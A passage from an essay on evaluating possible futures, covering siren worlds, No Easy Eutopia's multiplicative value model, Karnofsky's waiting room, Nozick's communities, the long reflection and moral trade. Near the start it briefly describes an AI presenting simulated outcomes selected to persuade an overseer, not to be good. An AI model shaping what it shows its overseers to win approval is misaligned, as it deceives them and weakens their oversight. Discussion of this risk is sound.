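Armstrong also describes "marketing worlds", which hide no deliberate evil but are designed to impress the inspector as much as possible. Very good worlds will usually impress the inspector less, because people with good lives don't spend their time announcing that they are happy. Karnofsky's survey may contain a small example, since the description that scored best simply stated that everyone was happy.

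One commenter compared the problem to overfitting, in which a statistical model matches random noise. Armstrong replied that the search has the wrong target, because it looks for worlds that people approve of instead of good ones. A judge who studies each future for longer will make smaller random errors, but she will still choose the future that is most persuasive after long study.

His remedy is to search less hard, either by choosing at random among the worlds people would call "really great" or by taking the first one they find. Siren worlds should be rare among these, though another commenter worried that slightly botched attempts at a good world might be common and look just as attractive. Lowering the standard for one quality also doesn't supply the others, so a judge who settles for slightly less happiness won't get more freedom unless she also looks for freedom.

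Armstrong also suggests considering only the futures that follow from 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions. That leaves 2²⁵, or about 33 million, which would still include about 34 siren worlds using the table's figures. His condition that none of the options be designed to pass the inspection matters more than the small number. An election manifesto wouldn't meet that condition, because its writers choose promises that will win votes.

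Another objection is that nobody can search through whole universes. Armstrong answered that people might still ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its plan, glance at the result, and approve or reject it. The designer would then need to present only one world.

### Falling for one's own vision

People can run this kind of search in their heads. If a woman revises the same daydream every evening and keeps the changes that please her, she will eventually have an imagined future selected for how much it pleases her.

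Yudkowsky's *Seduced by Imagination*, posted on 16 January 2009, warns mostly that daydreaming about the future can drain emotional energy from present life, especially when someone has just been hurt and most needs hope. He recommended comparing life now with the past, which at least shows how far people have come. The summary that MinibearRex (2013) reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] Seduced by Imagination* adds that specific, pleasant scenarios can make people forget what they don't know.

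Yudkowsky preferred vague hopes because we have little reliable information about the future. But vague hopes are hard to criticise. Nobody could have objected to the taboo on thanks in *Walden Two* if Skinner had written only that its members were kind to each other. Some readers also thought that people need concrete pictures to get excited about the future. One noted that some scenarios make people want to go out and work, while others make them drift into fantasy. It seems reasonable to write a vision down in detail, show it to people who are likely to dislike it, and then stop thinking about it for a while.

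### Flaws that nobody complains about

A future can also miss most of the available value even if nobody designed it to deceive. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and mostly-great if it has at least 50%. They define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They argue that mostly-great futures are a narrow target, which humanity is unlikely to hit without aiming at it. Whether people would aim at it, through convergence or compromise between moral views, is a separate question.

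*No Easy Eutopia* tests this idea on a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War is over, science advances safely, and Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and digital beings suffer very little. Most people would probably be delighted to learn that their great-grandchildren will live there, but the inhabitants could be making at least three serious mistakes.

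An attractive future could have the wrong population size. Suppose it has 100 billion people whose lives are worth 90 each on average, and the same resources could support 10 trillion lives worth 10 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the smaller population is worth 9 trillion and the larger one 100 trillion. A critical-level view subtracts a threshold from the value of each life before adding them up. If the threshold is 20, the smaller population is worth 7 trillion and the larger one −100 trillion. The inhabitants have no reason to notice that their population is too small or too large, because adding people needn't make anyone's life better or worse.

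The inhabitants could also wrong digital beings without making them suffer. They might own digital beings as people now own software. An owner could permanently switch off a digital clerk at the end of the day, even if the clerk enjoyed its work. This might be a disaster if death is bad in itself, or if it is wrong to own a being whose interests matter. But if digital beings were given the vote, they could multiply quickly and outvote everyone else, which would be a terrible loss if human values are especially important.

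The third possible mistake is about what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only how experiences feel. Other philosophers also count goods such as friendship and knowledge, or count whether people get what they want. These theories have similar practical implications today, since a sick person who recovers usually feels better, sees more of her friends and gets what she wanted. Their implications differ much more once people can design new kinds of minds. A future full of blissful "happiness machines" with no friends or knowledge could be nearly perfect if hedonism is right, and nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. If hedonism is right, a future of friendship, art and achievement could waste most of its resources. In both cases, the inhabitants may be perfectly content with a future that misses most of the value.

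Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that there is often no option that would be great on most reasonable views, though they don't claim to know the right answers. They add that many people in the past saw nothing wrong with slavery, and that most moral views today imply that the present contains some catastrophe. For example, opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans point to millions of children who die of preventable diseases.

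History is good evidence that whole societies can overlook terrible wrongs, but the range of present complaints is weaker evidence that the correct view is hard to satisfy. People who think the world is missing most of its value have a reason to write books and start movements, while people who think it is roughly fine don't, so demanding views may just be the ones we hear about.

### Multiplying the factors

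Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, in which case one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. A world of happy, free clones would do badly because its diversity is close to zero. In their toy model, the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value with *N* factors is 2^(−*N*), so each additional factor halves it. The version of the essay in MacAskill (2025), *Better Futures*, gives results for *N* = 5, which the table compares with the results if value were the average of the same five factors.

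| | Factors multiplied | Factors averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean value | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 75th percentile as a share of the 99.9th | 7% | 68% |
| Futures with at least half the value of the 99.9th | about 1.6% | about 69% |

If the factors multiply, a future that beats three quarters of the alternatives has only about 7% of the value of the best. For this figure, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, but they define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile. Using their definition raises the best value to about 0.64, so the future that beats three quarters of the others has about 5% of the best value, and only 0.6% of futures are mostly-great.

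This result comes mostly from multiplying the factors. If a happy, free society can make up for a lack of diversity, averaging them is more accurate, and most futures are mostly-great. The result also depends on how low a flaw can push a factor. If no factor can fall below 0.5, the average future has about a third of the best one's value even when the factors are multiplied.

The factors also probably aren't independent, since a society that thinks carefully about wellbeing is more likely to think carefully about digital beings. If all five factors always had the same value, only about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as the best, though that is eight times as many as before.

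Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model with an example from ordinary life. A person with good relationships, a comfortable home and a job she enjoys may still suffer from severe depression or chronic pain. Her wellbeing might then be closer to the average than to that of people for whom everything goes well.

This is plausible for depression, which spoils the enjoyment of everything else. But kidney failure is also a serious flaw in a life, and the dialysis patients were in almost as good a mood as healthy people. Mood isn't all that matters, but this result suggests that people can compensate for some serious problems. The healthy participants expected dialysis to ruin everything, as multiplying would imply. Anyone applying the model to a whole society should therefore ask which of the society's flaws would spoil everything else, as depression might, and which ones people could compensate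 for.

### Measuring value by gambles

To say that one future has 7% of another's value, we need a way to measure value. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles. They give the best feasible future *B* a value of 1 and human extinction *E*, with no worthwhile successors, a value of 0. The value of any other future *F* is the probability *p* at which

a guarantee of *F* is exactly as good as a chance *p* of *B* and a chance 1 − *p* of *E*.

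If the common-sense utopia is worth 0.07, then an 8% chance of the best future is better than a certainty of that utopia, even with a 92% chance of extinction. Few people would agree. The research organisation Forethought, which published the essay, admits in its newsletter that the authors' intuitions strongly favour the certain utopia over a 10% chance of the best future. The authors conclude that these intuitions are mistaken.

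The argument doesn't imply that anyone should take such a gamble. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish hoping for an outcome from choosing it, because it may be very wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people. A reader who rejects the gamble for that reason could still agree with them about which prospect is better.

The method also requires that any two prospects be comparable and that rankings of gambles follow certain consistency rules. Bostrom leaves open whether all lives are comparable, and Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable views don't fit these requirements.

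A future's value in this sense need not be proportional to the happiness it contains. Suppose the best future contains a million times as much happiness as the common-sense utopia, but someone would give up the utopia for a gamble between the best future and extinction only if the best future had at least an 80% chance. For her, the common-sense utopia has 80% of the best future's value. So people can agree about everything that happens in two futures and still disagree greatly about their relative value.

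How we measure a future's value affects what people should work on. MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future is worth 10% of the best possible one if it does, so its expected value is 8% of the best possible future's. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future perfect if humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. But if an ordinary good future is already worth 80% of the best one, each change would gain 16 points. MacAskill says improving the future may be harder than ensuring survival, which he considers the strongest argument against his approach.

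### Why a near-best future seems close

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the best futures look closer than they are because people find new things to want as their lives improve. A man may think his life would be almost perfect if he owned a house. Once he has one, he wants a garden, and perfection seems as far away as before. If society reached the common-sense utopia, its inhabitants might similarly get used to it and see a great deal left to improve. This could happen many times, so a near-best future could be much further away than it looks.

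But the man's later judgment may be the mistaken one. Perhaps the house did give him nearly everything he needed, and he wants the garden only because people are bad at staying satisfied. His dissatisfaction shows that his standards changed, but not which standard was right. So the way people's expectations reset is a good reason to distrust a feeling that the best future is close, but a weak reason to believe that it is far away.

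Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the comparison can also mislead because the inhabitants of a flawed future might never want anything better. They might even engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances, which would remove the complaints that now lead people to improve things.

### The case for an easier target

The most direct way to defend an easier target is to say that value has an upper limit. If 100 billion wonderful lives reach 80% of that limit, filling billions of galaxies can add at most the remaining 20%. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if it ranks a wide range of futures close to the best, and "fussy" if it ranks only a few that high.

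On views where value rises in proportion to resources, very few futures come close to the best one. Humanity could possibly influence about 20 billion galaxies. If all the others went to waste, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the best future's value. The best use of each galaxy may also be far better than a typical good use. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a preliminary survey in which more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People remember such moments poorly, so this is weak evidence, but it would be surprising if all good uses of a galaxy were about equally good.

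An upper limit on value doesn't necessarily make a view easygoing. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A small enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight, so doubling humanity's contribution would roughly double the value it adds. To make the view easygoing, the limit therefore has to apply to the difference humanity makes. A technical problem with such views is that they can prefer one gamble even when another is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some.

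The next choice is how to combine good and bad things. Let *g* be the amount of good, *b* the amount of bad, and *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), a simple function that never exceeds 1. One unit of good is the amount in the common-sense utopia, and one unit of bad is an equal amount of bad. That utopia is therefore worth *f*(1) = 0.5. Suppose a civilisation is spread across 10²² stars, and life is wonderful at all but two, where it is dreadful.

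- If we limit good and bad separately, its value is *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*), or about 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. Two bad stars out of 10²² keep it from being mostly-great.
- If we subtract the bad first, its value is *f*(*g* − *b*), which is almost exactly 1.

Only the second method gives an easygoing view. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible because a tiny change can matter too much. A million galaxies of misery balanced by a million galaxies of joy would be worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the value to 0.5. They also think such views are likely to favour extinction if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, because a small chance of an extremely bad future would then outweigh a large chance of a very good one.

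This is a serious problem for easygoing views, but the alternatives are strange too. If value rises in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that harder to believe than the million-galaxies example can reasonably keep an easygoing view. Moorhouse and MacAskill have shown that such a view is hard to state without odd results, but not that it is false.

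Someone unsure which view is right could average them. If she gives equal weight to three views that value the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, the average is about 0.53, so the utopia counts as mostly-great. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that is the wrong way to compare them.

People who agree on how likely each moral view is could still choose opposite plans, depending on how they compare the views. In the paper's example, a cautious plan offers a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious plan wins easily under the simple average, wins narrowly if we adjust each view for how widely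 its values vary across possible futures, and loses badly under a third method that compares the views in pairs.

In April 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum about how to do the most good, to ask questions about the series and criticize it. One reader disliked the essay's comparison of a near-best future to an island that a ship has to find, and preferred to picture society as a ship drifting through a sea of value. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse granted that some of the views the series argues against are coherent and "not totally doomed".

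He also conceded that measuring every future as a fraction of the best has a "missing mood", because it makes a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value sound barren. A couple in the common-sense utopia could have sixty happy years together, and those years would be just as happy even if a far better future had been possible.

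## Choosing a direction without a finished picture

Someone who can't say what the best future would be like can still say that there should be less cancer next year. Several writers have tried to build on judgments like this by ranking steps or procedures without specifying the final outcome. This requires much less imagination than judging a complete utopia, but people still have to judge the steps, and some steps would change the people judging them.

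### From a world without cancer to constant pleasure

Karnofsky hoped to avoid the dullness, sameness and strangeness of most utopias by describing a range of them. At one end is today's world without cancer. People still suffer and die, but hardly anyone would object to the change, and readers can also remove hunger, racism and whatever else they consider plainly bad. At the other end, everybody feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time. This could be a stupor, enlightenment, or one lovely moment that people relive forever without remembering it. Karnofsky expects few readers to want this and includes it only to complete the range.

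He also describes two points in between. In the more conservative one, everybody has health and comfort without having to work, and people spend their time on art, games and science far more ambitious than ours. One "song" begins with fifty years in the life of an invented person, who marries at about 25 and divorces at about 50, and it ends soon afterwards when this person wanders into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right music. People in this world still own property, compete, fail and get jealous. In the more radical one, meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone in the same world much calmer. Failure hurts them less and they envy each other less, but Karnofsky admits that this world already feels a little duller and stranger.

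The range makes the task easier because readers can compare each world with its neighbour. Karnofsky hopes they will each find some point that satisfies them, but the trade-off he describes doesn't guarantee that. Worlds further from the present have fewer evils but also less of what people love, and even the point with the best balance could be disappointing. People also disagree about several things at once. A woman who wants to keep jealousy but abolish inherited wealth won't find the world she wants anywhere in the range.

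### A waiting room with four doors

Karnofsky prefers a fifth option, in which everyone starts in a waiting room with a door to each of these four worlds. A person chooses a door and a rule for reconsidering. For example, she can remember the waiting room and return at any time by silently reciting a pass code. Or she can forget the room and find herself back there after ten years, free to resume her life or try another door. Anyone can design a new world and add a door for it.

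This would let people try lives they can't judge from a description. Karnofsky wants them to live long enough for about two tries of 60 to 70 years behind each door, or 480 to 560 years in total. Anyone who stays healthy that long is posthuman by Bostrom's definition, even if she always chooses the world most like ours.

It is less clear what a person who has forgotten the waiting room has consented to. She may have had a good reason to forget, since climbing a mountain might be less exciting for someone who could leave it with a pass code. Suppose she chooses the world without disease and her husband drowns in the third year. She would leave if she knew she could, but she has seven years to go. In the waiting room, she agreed to a decade that might include a terrible loss, but now that the loss has happened, she can't withdraw. Patients under general anaesthetic can't withdraw either, but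 they aren't awake and wishing the operation would stop. Karnofsky also stipulates that friends who remember the waiting room can't reliably convince her of it, so she can't count on them for help.

If she understood the risks, she consented to the gamble, but that is a weak reason to keep her there once she wants to leave. A better rule would let her ask in advance to wake up in the waiting room if she ever spends six months wishing for a different life. She could then forget the exit and still be able to leave. Children born behind a door are a harder case. Karnofsky says every citizen starts in the waiting room, but a newborn can't choose a door.

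Constant pleasure causes a different problem. A man who returns from ten years of bliss may choose to go straight back, but unless his mind has been restored to its earlier state, we would learn as little from his choice as from a heroin addict's choice to keep using.

### Many communities and a right to leave

Karnofsky's waiting room resembles the framework for utopia in the last part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). Nozick lists people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubts that one society could be best for all of them. He proposes that people be free to start whatever communities they like, try to attract members, and leave communities they dislike. A community may have very strict rules, as long as nobody has to join it. Nozick regards this as a filter. He argues that designers who don't know exactly what they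 are looking for do better to try many things and discard the failures than to draw up a single plan.

The filter works only if people leave bad communities more often than good ones. Suppose 5 communities in 100 are good, and each year 2% of people in good communities and 20% of people in bad ones move to a community picked at random. In the long run, about a third of the population will live in the five good communities. But if bad communities teach their members to be content, so that only 2% leave those too, the good ones will hold just 5% of the population, which is no more than their share of communities.

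If a community has shaped what its members want, the fact that few of them leave is therefore poor evidence that it is good. Sending some members to live elsewhere for a year and seeing how many come back would be more informative. But the year away would also shape what they want, so some outsiders should come to live in the community too.

A right to leave is least useful to children. A five-year-old can't exercise it, and by eighteen she has only the education her community gave her. Nozick recognised that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, and that their home community might consider it important that they don't. Even a girl who knows about a community of engineers may have left school too early to join it, and the engineers don't have to admit her. If no community will take her in, her right to leave is of little use. The framework could require every community to teach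 children enough to live elsewhere, and could provide at least one place that accepts everybody, but paying for this and enforcing it would take more government than Nozick wanted.

Communities can also harm people who never joined. If one of them breeds a dangerous virus, its neighbours can't avoid the risk by moving away, so some authority has to intervene. That authority also has to decide what counts as harm, and majorities may abuse this power. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a country where 51 small religions each have 1% of the population and the other 49% are atheists who hate religion. The Zoroastrians dislike the Taoists, so they go along with a ban on them, and later with bans on the Sikhs and the Jains. If members of banned religions no longer have a say, the atheists now outnumber the remaining believers 49 to 48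 and can ban any religion they like. The small religions would have done better to defend each other from the start, even the ones they disliked.

The same approach would help protect unusual communities, but this protection needs limits, because the community with the virus would ask for it too. The right to leave doesn't help beings that can't leave, such as farm animals or a digital clerk whose owner switches it off every evening, so they need separate protection.

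### One step at a time

Karnofsky thinks the world has improved through many small steps by different people at different times, and that this works much better than arguing about complete societies. He doesn't expect anyone to design a utopia and then build it. People who know what life was like before each step can judge it. If it becomes easy to be extremely calm, for example, many people may try it. Others may then decide that calm people make the world less interesting, and refuse to do the same.

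He gives the example of casual sex, which readers of *Brave New World* were supposed to find alarming. Many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, but people who want to be monogamous generally face no pressure to stop. A change that sounds awful when everyone has to make it can be fine when only the people who want it make it.

Alexander's essay, first published in 2012, contains the main objection. Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, and he refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. They then offer him the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he would still be unlikely to kill anyone, and the money could save lives.

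Suppose Gandhi is always comfortable with becoming up to five percentage points less reluctant to kill than he currently is. At first, he plans to stop at 95%. But after five pills he is at 95%, and he is now comfortable with going down to 90%. After twenty rounds, he has taken 100 pills, earned $100 million, and lost all his reluctance to kill.

Gandhi approved of every step, and each time he knew what the previous step had been like. So people's approval of each step isn't enough to show that the outcome will be good. But his case doesn't show that gradual change usually ends badly. The boy with the toy trains also changes gradually, comfortable with each next version of himself, and becomes an adult with different concerns. He gets reasons and experience along the way, whereas Gandhi's pills change what he wants without teaching him anything.

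Alexander says slippery slopes exist where a policy affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies. Unlike curing cancer, making everybody much calmer might make people less willing to object to the next proposal, because people who mind everything less will presumably mind the next change less too. By this test, the step between Karnofsky's two middle worlds is riskier than the step from our world to one without disease, even though both can happen gradually.

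### What a promise can fix

Alexander suggests that Gandhi should put up a "Schelling fence", a dividing line that he commits to in advance. He could swear to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He would then earn $5 million and keep nearly all his pacifism.

The threat works only if the later Gandhi still cares about the possessions, but a fence can also work without a threat. Alexander has the same trouble with a computer game that he means to stop playing at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth it, and at 12:10 they seem worth it again. He can stop if he sees the choice as one between stopping at midnight and playing until sunrise, because he still dreads being tired at work. Similarly, the Gandhi at 95% doesn't want to become a murderer, and he should realise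 that if he breaks his promise now, he will probably break the next one. A Gandhi at 10% might not care about becoming a murderer, so the fence has to be near the top of the slope.

Gandhi can't use a commitment to find out whether his original values were right. We approve of his fence because we also object to murder. If people in 1750 had been able to put a fence around their own morals, they might have preserved slavery. Gandhi also knows that 95% is safe, while nobody knows how much someone can change human emotions before people stop caring about the things that made them cautious. His commitment binds only himself, whereas a society's would also bind future people who never agreed to it.

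Committing to a procedure avoids some of these problems. Before anyone tries the surgeon's new emotion, a society could promise to switch it off in every volunteer after a year, wait, and ask again. That promise doesn't settle whether the emotion is good, and later generations could keep the promise whatever they conclude about the emotion.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord, who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, has proposed a commitment of this kind for all of humanity. In *The precipice* (2020), he warns against existential risk, the danger of getting locked into a bad set of futures through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent dystopia. In his three-phase strategy, humanity would first reach a state where existential risk is low and stays low, then hold a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then try to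 bring that future about.

In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord compares this to putting out the fires in a house and installing sprinklers before deciding what to do with it. He thinks people should reflect before they do something with the universe because they may not be able to revise the choice. The reflection could last as long as necessary. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects estimates that range from centuries to perhaps a million years.

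Waiting would only slightly reduce what humanity could eventually reach. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies move permanently out of reach each year, but Ord puts the annual loss at only about one part in five billion. Reflecting for 10,000 years would therefore lose about 0.0002% of the total. The risk of disaster in the meantime matters much more. Even if existential risk were as low as 1 in 100,000 per year, the chance of a catastrophe over 10,000 years would be about 10%. *What is existential security* makes the same point about any low but constant risk, and this is why Ord puts safety first.

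Individuals can lose far more than one part in five billion. About a hundred people die each minute, so roughly 5 billion would die during a century of waiting. If a reflection held back treatments for ageing, many of those deaths would result from the delay. One commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* doubted that people would accept this, since they would have to fund research on Alzheimer's disease while banning anything that let them live past 120.

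Somebody else might also make the choice while everyone is thinking. Suppose people face two permanent futures, one worth 100 and the other nothing, and have a 60% chance of picking the right one today and a 90% chance after reflection. Choosing now is worth 60, and waiting is worth 90 before we subtract the cost of delay. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that a dictator seizes the decision in the meantime and picks something worth 10. Waiting is then worth

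0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58,

which is slightly worse than choosing now. People who want time to reflect therefore have to prevent anyone from deciding early, and a body strong enough to do that could be very hard to dismantle. Creating it might be exactly the kind of permanent choice that the reflection is supposed to postpone.

Hanson (2021) makes a related objection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. He argues that many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take what amounts to a "world government". People would also get used to a static world of discussion and might come to see it as ideal. If any small group could veto an end to the reflection, it might go on forever.

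Another commenter replied that the reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only irreversible ones. Someone else replied that if the difficulty of reversing a change doesn't matter, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. Both points are reasonable and suggest that a workable version would be much more limited than a halt to all change. It could forbid a few specific things, like altering everybody's emotions at once, while letting people keep changing their marriages and music.

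A stricter reflection might also fail at its own task. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* suggests that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This is especially plausible for posthuman futures, because people who discuss new emotions for 10,000 years without letting anyone feel one would be like Jackson's Mary, who knows all about colour but has never seen red. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people should spend a long time correcting their own flaws before they build extremely powerful technologies, because they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad. But correcting flaws changes the people who do the judging, so they would need to set limits on that change in advance, like Gandhi's fences.

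### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill generalises the idea. A viatopia is a temporary stage that puts a society "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what such a future would be like. The long reflection is one possible example. MacAskill compares a viatopia to the higher ground that lost travellers should climb to even if they don't know where they ought to go.

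MacAskill presents this as an alternative to two other approaches. The first, utopianism, is to choose an ideal society and aim for it, but he notes that later generations have found most such ideals appalling. The second is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended this as "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called a similar view "protopianism". MacAskill doubts that the second approach will be enough if superintelligent AI brings many huge problems at once, because people will have to decide which to deal with first.

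MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of goods that a rational person wants whatever else she wants, such as health and freedom of thought. His provisional list of such goods for societies includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. He also wants a society that keeps many futures possible, helps people reflect on their values, and lets better arguments win over time.

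These goals can conflict. Scientific knowledge that helps people cure diseases can also help them create new ones. Keeping every future possible includes the terrible ones, and the stability that MacAskill also wants would close off some futures. His own example of a conflict is whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow down to become wiser. The list gives reasons for both without weighting them. It still helps rule out outcomes such as war or dictatorship, which would do badly on nearly every item.

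It is also hard to know whether a society is on track. Millions of teenagers have grown up, so we know that education keeps their options open, but no civilisation has yet reached a near-best future. MacAskill's claim that good waystations are easier to recognise than good destinations is plausible for things like avoiding nuclear war, but less certain for "better arguments and ideas win out", because somebody has to judge which arguments are better.

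### Whether reflection would bring agreement

Reflection will help most if it leads people to similar conclusions. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely, even in good conditions, that most people with power would come to hold roughly the right moral view and want to act on it.

People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once people can design new kinds of minds. Hedonists and their critics, for example, would then want very different futures. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two people who set off in slightly different directions are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

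Past moral progress is also weak evidence, partly because the people who judge it hold modern values. Another reason is that some of it happened because mistreated groups protested and went on strike. Chickens can't do this, and Forethought adds that people could design digital minds that never complain.

The central argument depends on what morality is:

1. Suppose there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. They may strike most people as very strange, so people could learn them and not care, or prefer not to learn them.
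2. Suppose instead that what is right for each person to pursue depends on what she would want after reflecting in her own way. Nothing then pulls different people towards the same answer. Even two committed hedonists would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.
3. In either case, wide agreement on a narrow target is unlikely.

The argument is fairly convincing if the target is narrow. But on an easygoing view, people could disagree about the best kind of brain and still end up close to the best future. The argument's first step is also partly a guess, since moral truths might be quite familiar.

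Greater wealth might make people more generous, because someone who already has everything she wants loses little by giving the rest away. But billionaires today give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year, by the essay's rough estimate. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival.

### Bargaining instead of agreeing

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. A collector with a small share of the world's wealth can buy most of the surviving Roman coins that show Julius Caesar, because he wants them much more than their owners do. People can trade for moral reasons in the same way. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, he can agree to recycle in exchange for her no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

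The gains from trade could be enormous. Suppose 99% of people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and care little about anything further away, while 1% want as much happiness as possible everywhere. If they divide the galaxies in proportion to their numbers, the minority gets 1% of what it wants. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and trades away the rest, both groups get nearly everything they want.

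Trade helps much less when both sides want every galaxy. They may still find a compromise. For example, if one side wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, they could create beings who have both. But two groups who want the whole universe to worship different gods have little to offer each other.

Threats are a more serious danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless a person who does care hands over her resources. Even if people rarely carry out such threats, the results could destroy much of the future's value. The table gives the essay's rough conclusions about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future.

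| If the right moral view… | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| limits total value, subtracts bad from good first, and doesn't weigh bad much more heavily | Likely | Likely |
| does the same, but weighs bad much more heavily | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| limits good and bad separately | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| lets value rise with resources without limit | Uncertain or unlikely | Unlikely, unless rival views can share resources |

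Trade also needs power to be spread among many people. If only a few have it, perhaps none of them will hold the right view, and nobody will bargain on its behalf. A majority could also ban things that only a minority values, as in Alexander's country of small religions. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments like these raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%, which is still low and only a personal judgment.

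A long reflection could make a bargain harder to reach. Forethought notes that people who aren't yet rich might get most of what they want from ordinary goods, while very rich people may want things they can never have enough of. People's views may also drift further apart over that time. They could try to agree on a few rules early, such as a ban on threats, and decide later how to divide the galaxies. But Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system able to prevent threats, and somebody who expects to win by making threats has little reason to agree to a ban.
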